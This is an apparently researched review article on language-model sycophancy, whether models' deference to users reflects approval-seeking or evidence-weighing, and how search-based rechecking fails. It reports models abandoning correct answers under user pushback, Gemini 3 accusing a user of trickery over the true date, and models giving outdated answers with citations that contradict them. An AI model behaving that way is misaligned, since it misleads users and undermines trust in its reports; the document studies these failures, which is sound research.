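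The user's false claim increased wrong answers by about the same amount whether or not the user would see the reply. This counts against the idea that models calculate what will please the reader. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, because a model rewarded for agreement in training might continue to agree without considering who is reading. Both prompts also stated that approval would not affect the model's score, which may have weakened any motive to please in both conditions.

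### Resisting users and ignoring evidence

If a model's deference to users is part of a wider tendency to change its answers, a model that resists users should also resist better sources. To test this, Shapira and colleagues filled half of their set with questions that a model had initially got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
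|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would score 50% on this set. Opus 5 scored 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of the right suggestions from credible sources, even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 scored 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Neither model was good at separating right suggestions from wrong ones, though Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone.

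Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, which would make it resist any contradiction. To control for this, the researchers compared each model with itself after adding instructions against sycophancy, such as not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Although the instructions mentioned only the user, they also made the models less likely to adopt answers from other sources. The reductions for the user and for other sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for two open models, whose internal activations the researchers also tried adjusting.

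*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to update. Its evidence includes short notes grounded in Wikipedia text, which give a model something to assess. Most of the credible sources in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues were just a label and an answer, such as "A domain expert says the answer is" followed by an option. A model that ignores such a sentence might still update on a page with dates and quotations, so the 27% probably understates how readily Opus 5 updates on good evidence.

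### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviors can rise and fall together without sharing a cause inside the model. Shapira and colleagues therefore pruned (set to zero) the weights they found to support sycophancy in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then checked whether the models had also become less responsive to other sources.

To choose the weights, they collected 512 cases for each model in which it gave way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For each weight w, they estimated how much its removal would change the loss ℓ, which is the negative log probability of the sycophantic reply:

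change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A positive score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million. The examples used to select the weights contained no correct suggestions and no claims from experts, reference works or tools.

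Pruning reduced how often the models gave in to users. When a user disputed a correct answer without giving a reason, Llama gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, and Qwen 14.8%, down from 38.1%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models left the rates almost unchanged, at 84.7% and 37.9%.

The models didn't become generally worse at using their context. In one control task, they had to work out from a few examples what made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" meant. Llama's accuracy changed from 90% to 88% when the labels stood for sentiment and from 42% to 43% when they stood for news topics. Performance on reading, knowledge and coding tasks also changed little.

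Pruning weakened the models' response to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log odds in the direction it supported, before and after pruning.

| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the right answer after a wrong one | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
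| Suggests a wrong answer after a right one | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

For Llama, the harm was greater than the benefit. Its response to correct suggestions from reliable sources fell by 53%, but its response to wrong suggestions from users fell by only 35%. Qwen did better, with its response to the correct suggestions falling by 25% and its response to the wrong ones by 42%.

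The original figures also show how much weight these models gave to unsupported claims. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, Llama's shift of 5.59 after a user's wrong suggestion corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 270. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time warrants a ratio of only 27 if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Llama also gave reliable sources too much weight, with a ratio of about 660 for their wrong suggestions, and barely distinguished them from an anonymous user. These are small models from 2024, and large commercial models may distinguish the two better.

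#### How much the two sets of weights overlap

The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only cases where the model gave way to reliable sources. The new set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. With 1,000 weights chosen from billions, chance would produce almost no overlap. Weights chosen for plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%.

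An overlap of a third between user and source is evidence of shared machinery, but it is a little under half the overlap the researchers found when they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples (84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen). The gap could reflect a special response to users, or just the different wording of the prompts.

Pruning had no consistent effect on flattery or on excessive agreement with users' moral and personal judgments. The evidence account may therefore not explain behavior such as praising a bad poem, even if it is right about factual disputes.

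### What preference training contributes

Defenders of the approval account can reply that developers have seen user ratings make a model more agreeable. OpenAI gave such an explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, for a 2025 update to ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback could favor agreeable replies.

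This shows that ratings can increase sycophancy, but not that they create it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example replies, and preference training teaches it to favor replies that people or other models preferred.

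For the factual part of the study, the models answered 500 math problems and 500 medical questions. GPT-5.5 then wrote rebuttals at four levels:

- Simple: the user rejects the answer and names another.
- Expertise: the user also claims to be an expert in the field.
- Justification: the user adds two or three sentences of argument.
- Citation: the user cites an invented paper, with an author, title, journal and abstract.

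Each rebuttal appeared once after the model's answer and once as a note before the question. The table shows the share of cases, across all eight versions, in which a model that had first answered correctly then gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
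| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Base models gave way most often, although nobody had yet trained them to please users. This fits the evidence account, but the base models' prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. The later training stages give a fairer comparison. Preference training lowered the rate of giving way in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Across this test and two others, on opinions and social advice, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

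Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect in one case. An intermediate version of SmolLM3, trained on reasoning examples, gave way 24.5% of the time, compared with 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues point out that the approval account could still be right indirectly. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning comes from large commercial models that have already had preference training, so a small model could learn agreeable habits from their replies before its own preference training begins. In all three families, the preferred replies in the preference data also scored higher on the researchers' measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

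That measure is rather crude, since it compares a model's activations on a text with a pattern found when models agree with users' opinions. Some of the highest-scoring training data were math problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson. The measure may partly detect names and a friendly tone, so the stage-by-stage tests are better evidence.

#### Reasons and citations

The models in this study had no sound way to tell good support from bad in the rebuttals, because GPT-5.5 invented the arguments and papers even when the user's answer was right. A model without search cannot check whether a paper exists, so it can judge only the argument and its own confidence in the answer.

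Some of the final models still conceded more often when they were wrong. On math problems, Tülu 3 replaced 62.3% of its wrong answers with right ones and 24.6% of its right answers with wrong ones. OLMo 3 seemed to do slightly better than chance overall, with rates of 72.0% and 67.9%. Within each subject, though, it abandoned right answers at least as often as it corrected wrong ones. In math, it corrected 37.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 60.6% of its right ones. In medicine, the rates were 80.0% and 81.6%. The combined figures reverse the pattern because most of OLMo's wrong answers were about medicine, where it changed its answers more often. The comparison is slightly biased against the model because swapping one wrong answer for another does not count as a correction.

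Because Yang and colleagues combine all four levels of rebuttal, their results do not show how much an invented citation adds. The appendix to Shapira and colleagues' study gives a better idea of what a reason adds, although the reasons in it were nearly empty. In one, the user said that "the relevant principle" supported their option but did not name the principle. Llama gave way 84.7% of the time to pushback without a reason and 89.7% of the time to pushback with one. For Qwen, the rates were 38.1% and 72.1%. Qwen seems to have responded to the form of an argument, since the reasons had so little content to assess. Models similarly accepted an analyst's impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

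### The extra pull of the user

The approval account also has support in the results of Shapira and colleagues. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user attributed it to someone else. Since neither claim has any support, there is no obvious reason to treat the user's as stronger evidence.

A model may give a user's own claim more weight than a third party's for reasons unrelated to approval. A statement such as "I saw another person answer this question, and they picked [an option]" is hearsay about a stranger. The user does not endorse the answer and may be repeating it because it seems doubtful. The model may also assume that someone asking about a subject knows more about it than a random acquaintance. Under Bayes' rule, either assumption would justify giving the user's own claim some extra weight.

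The position of the user's objection may also add to its influence. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) found that all the models it tested favored whichever answer came last, and that they agreed with the user more when the user's opinion came last. In a dispute, the user's objection is nearly always the last message before the model replies.

A less noticed result in the appendix is harder to explain if models treat the user's view as evidence. In some prompts, the user only expressed a wish for a wrong answer, with sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by that option. A wish is not evidence that the answer is true, yet Llama gave way 57.7% of the time, about as often as when the user stated a belief (57.4%). Qwen gave way 73.6% of the time to a wish and 51.3% to a belief.

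This could be simple approval-seeking or obedience, since "Please let it be" followed by an option is close to an instruction, and the model had to reply with a single letter and couldn't explain its choice. A brief instruction to check the user's claims before agreeing lowered Llama's rate for wishes to 4.3%, but its rate for beliefs only to 21.8%. Qwen's rate for wishes fell less, from 73.6% to 41.8%. A general tendency to accept claims probably explains much of the deference in factual disputes, with some additional willingness to give users what they want.

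### How an objection changes the answer inside the model

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) locates where a user's opinion enters a model's calculation. A model processes text in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. The paper studies three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using science questions that the models answered correctly until a user endorsed a wrong option.

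For each question, they recorded the model's activations without the user's opinion. They then ran the prompt with the opinion and replaced the activations at one layer, or from one attention head, with the recorded ones. If this restored the right answer, the replaced part must have helped carry the user's influence. To separate the opinion's effect from ordinary answering, they also swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion. This should also change the letter the model gives, because the right answer now has a different letter.

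In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to influence the answer around layer 12, but the answer was not settled until layer 17. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion, and other heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Disabling the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

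The heads responded to the user's meaning, not just the wording. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest element instead of naming it, and eight of ten were also the same when the user first saw the right answer and then proposed a wrong one.

For a bare "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. This matches the distinction in Bayes' rule between evidence against one answer and evidence for another. A remedy that works when users insist on 1934 may therefore not work when they only say that 1932 is wrong.

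These findings do not decide between the two accounts, because Chen and colleagues attributed every opinion to the user. The same early heads might also carry a claim from a professor or a web page. Their accuracy test could not show this because its questions contained no added claim. Anyone who wanted to disable these heads would need to check whether the model could still accept a correction from a good source.

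### When Gemini 3 refused to believe the date

A model can also reject a correct claim from a user who has good evidence for it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and cofounder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on November 18, 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it rejected the claim.

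According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It rejected Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025 as fake and accused him of trickery. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologized. Business Ghana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it describing "a massive case of temporal shock".

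Part of the mistake was the model's initial belief about the date. Companies release models months after collecting the training data, and people keep using them for even longer. Before Karpathy wrote anything, the model should have treated it as likely that 2024 was over. If it was instead 99% confident that the year was 2024, a user's contrary claim with a likelihood ratio of 4 would lower that confidence only to 96%. As with the World Cup example, the model needed to distinguish what was true when training ended from what was true at the time of the conversation.

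The other part was how the model explained the evidence. If the year were 2024, an article from 2025 could exist only if somebody had faked it. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a user doing this. A convincing article then has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favor of 2025. But if the model has already concluded that this user is playing a trick, such an article is about equally likely in either year, and the ratio falls to about 1. More articles from the same user don't help, just as more copies of one web page add no independent support. Each refusal also stays in the conversation and may make the next one more likely, because the model tends to stick to its earlier answers.

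The model could doubt a fact in Karpathy's messages and believe the same fact in a search result because he did not control the search. This reaction was reasonable given that the model suspected him. The suspicion itself was unreasonable, because a false date is an odd thing to invent and his evidence fitted an ordinary explanation that the model should have considered from the start.

This behavior is quite different from that of most models tested by Shapira and colleagues, which treated a user's report of a tool result almost like the result itself. The two cases are not closely comparable, because the experiment averaged many answers to academic questions, whereas the Gemini episode was one conversation about a fact on which the model was unusually resistant to correction. Gemini 3 was also not among the four models in the experiment. Still, correcting either error could make the other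 worse, because a model that accepts every reported result will accept an invented one, and a model that relies only on its own tools will reject a true report whenever those tools are switched off.

It is unclear why Gemini 3 was so suspicious. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post about the model's doubts that the present is real, wondered whether Google had made it resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Attackers often try to make a model believe strange things about its situation, so training against them might also make it doubt honest users. This is only a guess, but it would be another case where a defense against bad claims also leads a model to reject good ones.

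## What must go right when a model rechecks by searching

Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could search, which suggests a simple way to settle disputes: have the model look the answer up again. The argument that this will work has five premises:

1. The model decides to search.
2. Its queries do not presuppose the disputed claim.
3. The search finds the decisive page, and the model opens it.
4. The passage outweighs the earlier answer.
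5. The model delivers the revised answer.

If all five steps succeed and the page is right, the dispute ends with the answer the page supports. One failure can leave a wrong answer in place, and small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested everything after the decision to search. They recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model, put it back into the conversation, and varied the evidence the model received. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions that each take several steps to answer and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have labeled the documents that contain the answers.

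### Deciding to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured how often commercial models choose to search when answering 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts reported in the news on November 17 and 18, 2025, probably after the models' training data ended, and half were general knowledge. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer". The table shows how often each model used its vendor's search tool. Time words include years, "recent" and "latest".

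| Model | General knowledge | News, with a time word | News, without a time word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 62% | 66% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast mostly searched when they needed to, although the wording of the question affected them. Mistral Small did not search on 152 of the news questions. On 90 of those, it chose "Not enough information to answer", even though a search could have supplied the information. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly.

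The comparison between models is less reliable than these figures suggest. The researchers told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they had not memorized, but because of a bug in the test program, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 recorded searches on news questions, and 31 of its explanations mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that the search results never reached Haiku's final answer, although these explanations resemble Gemini 3's reaction to the year 2025. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash but could not tell when it had searched.

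These models date from 2024 and 2025. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, cite a study by Sahil Kale in which four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) still found that models differed widely in when they searched and that searching did not always improve their replies.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test what happens after a user objects. The question about the bridge concerns an old, fixed fact and contains no time word, so a model that is confident of 1932 may treat it as general knowledge and not search. Skipping the search was reasonable for the general-knowledge questions in their test, since every model answered at least 98.5% of them correctly from memory, but it would be a mistake for a model that was confident and wrong. An objection might prompt such a model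 to search, but a user who wants a search would do better to ask for one.

### Writing the query

A model that rechecks the bridge's date could search for "bridge opening date" or for "bridge opened 1932". Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query, so the second query favors pages that give 1932, even if that date is wrong. If the user insists on 1934, the model could likewise put that date in the query. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that models use the user's earlier messages when they reformulate queries.

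CoBiT (2026), a test by Qile Wan, Lizhen Qu and colleagues, uses pairs of scientific claims to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. According to Pagadala and colleagues, the test covers both reranking, in which a program reorders the search results, and generation, in which a model writes the answer. A Monash University description of a student project that Qu supervises summarizes the finding that retrieval systems can systematically favor evidence that fits a query's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. For instance, a query asking whether a supplement prevents a disease can produce an answer that cites the positive trials and omits the negative ones.

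*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested queries that contained a user's misconception. A standard reranking program put a passage with the correct answer among the top five results for 66.8% of these queries. The paper's own program, which promotes corrective passages, did so for 77.8%. With the standard program, a model that read only the top five passages would therefore not have seen the correct answer for about a third of the queries. Some of those failures would probably have occurred with neutral queries too.

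People can also go wrong when they do their own searching. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

#### When the search program expects an answer

A neutral query doesn't guarantee a neutral search. Many systems use a dense retriever, a program built on a language model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how closely the numbers match. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, showed that the retriever's own parametric knowledge affects this ranking. For each of eight retrievers, they took 1,000 facts and wrote two sentences about each fact that differed only in the answer. They then measured how strongly the retriever expected the standard answer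 before it saw either sentence:

expectation = log P(standard answer) − log P(alternative answer)

The two sentences were equally relevant to the query, so this expectation should not have affected their scores. But with every retriever, the sentence containing the standard answer tended to have a larger scoring advantage when the expectation was stronger (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The correlations were weaker but still positive (0.13 to 0.30) when that sentence did not address the question. It is as if "Clara Holm painted the bridge" scored higher in a search for the bridge's designer because Holm was the retriever's expected answer.

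The danger is greatest for facts that have changed. A retriever trained on text that ends in 2025 would have learned that Argentina are the world champions, so it might rank an old page about them above a report of Spain's victory. It is unclear how large the effect is in practice, because Avigad and colleagues used single sentences and included only facts for which the retriever already favored the standard answer.

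#### How a wrong answer affects an agent's search

Pagadala and colleagues let two open models, Qwen3.5 35B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, search for answers to 100 questions. In some runs, the conversation already contained the model's wrong answer, worded as a best guess. Qwen3.5's queries then named the wrong answer 9 percentage points more often, and Nemotron's 2 points more often.

This had little effect on which pages Qwen3.5 found. The researchers compared the first 50 pages from a run with the wrong answer and a run without it. Of all the pages in either set, 63.9% appeared in only one. The figure was 63.8% for two runs that both lacked the wrong answer, so the difference was no larger than ordinary variation between runs. With the wrong answer, Qwen3.5 found slightly more of the pages that contained the right one. A query that names a wrong answer can test it, and questions with several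 steps offer many other clues to search for.

A correct suggestion in the conversation helped the search more. With it, Qwen3.5 found 57.9% of the labeled answer pages, up from 50.4%, and Nemotron found 35.2%, up from 24.6%. A user who names the right answer when objecting may therefore help the model find evidence for it.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that different models fail at different steps of a search. The study gave models a wrong hypothesis before they searched and made balanced sets of sources available for the wrong and right answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mainly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, and Qwen3-Next mainly failed to open it. Claude Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it and still went wrong. When the hypothesis came from the user, trust in the user or sycophancy could explain the failures just as well as confirmation bias.

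### Finding the page and opening it

A search tool typically gives the model a list of page titles, each with a short excerpt. The model sees the full text only if it opens the page. Walters and colleagues studied how often models skip this step, using 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026. In one test, dated August 8, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed that Chriss was chief executive, citing PayPal's own website.

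When Luna searched with its own tool, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same list of ten results for each fact. Luna opened no page in 9.9% of these cases, gpt-oss-120b in 2.6% and Qwen3 8B in 76.0%. How often a model reads pages therefore depends on the search setup as well as the model.

Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For open models answering sports questions, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Part of the gap may come from differences between models, since Qwen3 8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate. Still, with the shared results, the models answered 85.8% to 95.4% of the plain questions correctly, while Luna answered 23.3% correctly without search.

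Pagadala and colleagues used harder questions, which a snippet is less likely to settle. They ran a smaller experiment on 25 questions with Qwen3.5 and 26 with Nemotron. In one condition, they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, with its usual title and a 500-character preview. The table shows how often the agents saw such a page in their results and how often they opened a source with the decisive passage.

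| | Nemotron, no earlier answer | Nemotron, wrong earlier answer | Qwen3.5, no earlier answer | Qwen3.5, wrong earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search: answer page listed | 42% | 31% | 44% | 44% |
| Ordinary search: decisive source opened | 19% | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Answer page placed first: decisive source opened | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% |

Even when the answer page was at the top of the list, the agents failed to open a decisive source more than half the time. The wrong earlier answer had no consistent effect on what they opened. A single question changes these figures by about four points. Placing the page first raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points. Nemotron's rose by 10, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 25.

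Returning 20 results per search instead of five also hardly changed the agents' accuracy (+0.5 points). The longer lists included 8.6 points more of the answer pages, but the agents opened those pages no more often.

The two agents also repeated the wrong answer for different reasons. In the experiment with 100 questions, Qwen3.5 ended with the wrong answer ten times. An answer page had appeared in its search results in eight of those cases, but it had opened one in only three, so it needed to open more of the pages it found. Nemotron ended with the wrong answer 21 times and had never found an answer page in those cases, so it needed better searches.

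Better ranking helps when the system puts passages straight into the context. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), reranking raised accuracy in 15 of 20 combinations of model and amount of text, and lowered it in two. The models in that test did not have to choose what to open.

### Weighing the passage against the earlier answer

Walters and colleagues tested models on about 50 outdated sports claims, either making the model find the relevant Wikipedia page in search results or including the page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the page and none when the page was in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, so most of these two models' failures came from not reading the page. Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

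The main experiment by Pagadala and colleagues also removed searching altogether. They screened all 830 questions with four open models: Qwen3.5, Nemotron, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. For each model, they kept questions that it had answered wrongly from memory and for which they could assemble suitable passages. This left 709 different questions. They varied two things:

- The evidence: no passages, related passages without the answer, passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer, or up to 3,000 words that included the answer.
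- The wrong answer: absent, stated by the model as a guess, stated by the model with confidence, or stated by a user who was certain and asked the model to confirm it.

Each model faced nearly every combination for each of its questions, which gave 26,665 test conditions. The table covers the cases where the passages included the right answer. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the same passages without the wrong answer.

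| Model | Questions | Change after its own confident answer | Change when the user insists | Replies that repeat the insisting user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 | 1.1% |
| Nemotron | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 | 49.1% |
| Gemma | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 | 4.7% |

Qwen3.5 and Gemma nearly always followed a passage containing the correct answer over the earlier error, even when the user insisted on the error. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3% when the user insisted, and most of its errors repeated the user's answer. The models had different sets of questions, but on the 122 they shared, Nemotron still repeated the insisting user's answer 51 times, compared with four times for gpt-oss and once each for Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

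gpt-oss failed in a different way. When the user insisted, it failed to give the correct answer to 67 questions that it otherwise got right. It abstained on 34 of them, adopted the user's answer on 19, gave another wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on two. Abstaining is better than confirming the user's error, though it leaves the error uncorrected.

The insisting condition changes the speaker, the wording and the request together, so it's unclear which caused the losses. The request to confirm may explain many of the abstentions, since declining to confirm the claim could count as abstaining. The wording matters too. In the search experiment, the models ended with the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when the user had suggested it and 14.7% when it was their own earlier guess. In a comparison where both speakers used the same words, the average difference was zero, though Qwen3.5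 was 7 points more likely to adopt the user's answer and Nemotron was 7 points less likely.

The experiment also differs from a dispute because the user insisted on a wrong answer that the model had itself given from memory, as if the user and the model had both said 1932 and only the page gave 1934. In a dispute, the user contradicts the model's remembered answer. If that answer is wrong and the user gives the right date, a correct page should more easily override the model's memory, but the study did not test this.

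#### When the search finds nothing decisive

After an unsuccessful search, a model may repeat its earlier error. When the supplied passages were on topic but lacked the answer, and the model's earlier wrong answer was confident, 81.8% of the replies that gave an answer repeated the error, compared with 9.2% when the passages contained the right answer. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it had only the on-topic text, but when its own confident wrong answer was added to the conversation, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. A user could mistake such a recheck for confirmation, although the model had found no new evidence for its answer.

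Short, well-chosen excerpts were almost always enough to stop a model from repeating a wrong answer. In a smaller study with nine questions and five models, none of the 180 replies to decisive excerpts repeated it. When the researchers tested two of the models on more questions, one of 132 replies did. These tests used the mildest wording, in which the model had offered the wrong answer as a guess, so they don't show that a good excerpt would also work when the user insists.

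#### Earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a system keeps this text, the text may contain a conclusion that newer evidence contradicts. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason about an edited passage, for example one with the wrong birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They then replaced the edited passage with the original. To answer, the model either continued from its old reasoning or received a new request containing the old reasoning followed by the original passage.

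| Model | Followed the current passage when continuing | Followed the current passage in a new request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.1% | 60.1% |

The order of the text explains most of the difference for Gemma and Qwen3. When the new request put the passage before the old reasoning, their rates fell by 36.4 and 31.3 points. Qwen3 14B followed the current passage 86.6% of the time when it reasoned afresh, but only 12.9% when it kept its old reasoning and was told to check it against the evidence.

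Rechecking after a dispute should usually resemble the favorable arrangement, because the model gets the search results after its earlier answer and can reason about them before it replies. A system that fetches new pages but answers from its old reasoning would lose much of the benefit.

Walters and colleagues examined a similar competition inside three open models. Their prompts contained a fact sheet that gave a footballer's old club (Newcastle United for Anthony Gordon) and a Wikipedia page that gave his new one (Barcelona). They used the activations at each layer to estimate how strongly the model favored each club. When Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b failed, they favored the new club for part of the upper layers but switched to the old one near the end. Gemma 4 31B kept favoring the old club.

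The page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old one. The clearest difference between failures and successes was that the page lowered the old club's score much less in the failures. The model had therefore registered the new information without giving it enough weight. The researchers did not alter the activations to test what caused the failures, so these findings are only observational. The fact sheet also stated the old club, so the results cannot show how much of the old club's score came from memory.

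### Delivering the revised answer

To test the last step, Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage in the system message, the text that a model receives before the conversation starts. The agents did not need to find or open anything, but they could still search. Supplying the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

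Qwen3.5 answered 23 of its 25 questions correctly when the conversation contained no earlier answer, and 21 when it contained a wrong one. Nemotron answered 12 of 26 correctly with no earlier answer and 9 with a wrong one. It generally understood the passages, since it was right in 93 of 104 replies when it had the same passages and no search tool.

Nemotron often failed to stop searching. In 19 of its 51 completed runs with the passage, it searched until the 20-round limit and then returned no text, even when the researchers took its tools away and asked for a final answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read.

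A few of the other apparent failures came from scoring. The program did not accept answer lines in bold type, and accepting them would raise Nemotron's totals from 12 and 9 to 14 and 11. In a separate check with Qwen3 4B, all 800 replies were correct, but many had a source label after the answer that the program treated as part of it. This made a wrong earlier answer appear to reduce the number of correct replies from 154 out of 400 to zero.

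The search interventions used only about 25 questions per model, with one run per condition. The researchers chose questions for which they had suitable excerpts, which had been reviewed by a language model rather than a person. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning and capped their reply length. The 19 silent runs show that an agent can fail after it has the evidence, but they don't reliably indicate how often other agents do so.

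A model can also give an outdated answer with a citation that makes it look checked. When Walters and colleagues asked models for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. A user who trusted the citation without opening the link would think the search had settled the dispute.

The reply alone rarely shows which step failed. Pagadala and colleagues recommend recording the queries, the ranked results, the pages opened, the passages placed in the context, the reason the agent stopped and the final answer. The table shows how each failure would appear in such a record.

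| Stage | What the record shows | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | No query | Mistral Small did not search on 98% of news questions without a time word (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) |
| Writing the query | Queries contain the disputed claim, and contrary evidence ranks low or is missing | A standard reranker left the correct answer out of the top five for 33.2% of queries with a misconception (*Beyond Semantic Relevance*) |
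| Finding the page | No answer page in the results | Nemotron found none in 69% of ordinary searches that began with a wrong answer (Pagadala and colleagues) |
| Opening the page | The answer page is listed, but the agent opens no decisive source | With an answer page placed first and a wrong earlier answer, this happened in 54% of Nemotron's runs and 64% of Qwen3.5's (Pagadala and colleagues) |
| Weighing the passage | The passage is in the context, but the reply repeats the error | Nemotron repeated an insisting user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time (Pagadala and colleagues) |
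| Delivering the answer | The passage is in the context, but the agent reaches its search limit and returns nothing | This happened in 19 of Nemotron's 51 runs (Pagadala and colleagues) |

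## Whether concession follows the truth or the latest text

A model can carry out every step of a recheck correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the page it found may be wrong. When it concedes after reading a page, it may have weighed the page against what it had memorized, or it may have copied the newest text in its context. If the page is right, the user gets the same reply either way. A test that distinguishes the two must include some wrong pages and count concessions separately for right and wrong first answers.

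### Measuring truth-tracking

Truth-tracking is the concession rate on wrong first answers minus the concession rate on right ones. A model that gives up 50% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones scores 30 points. A model scores zero if it gives up 90% of both, or if it never concedes.

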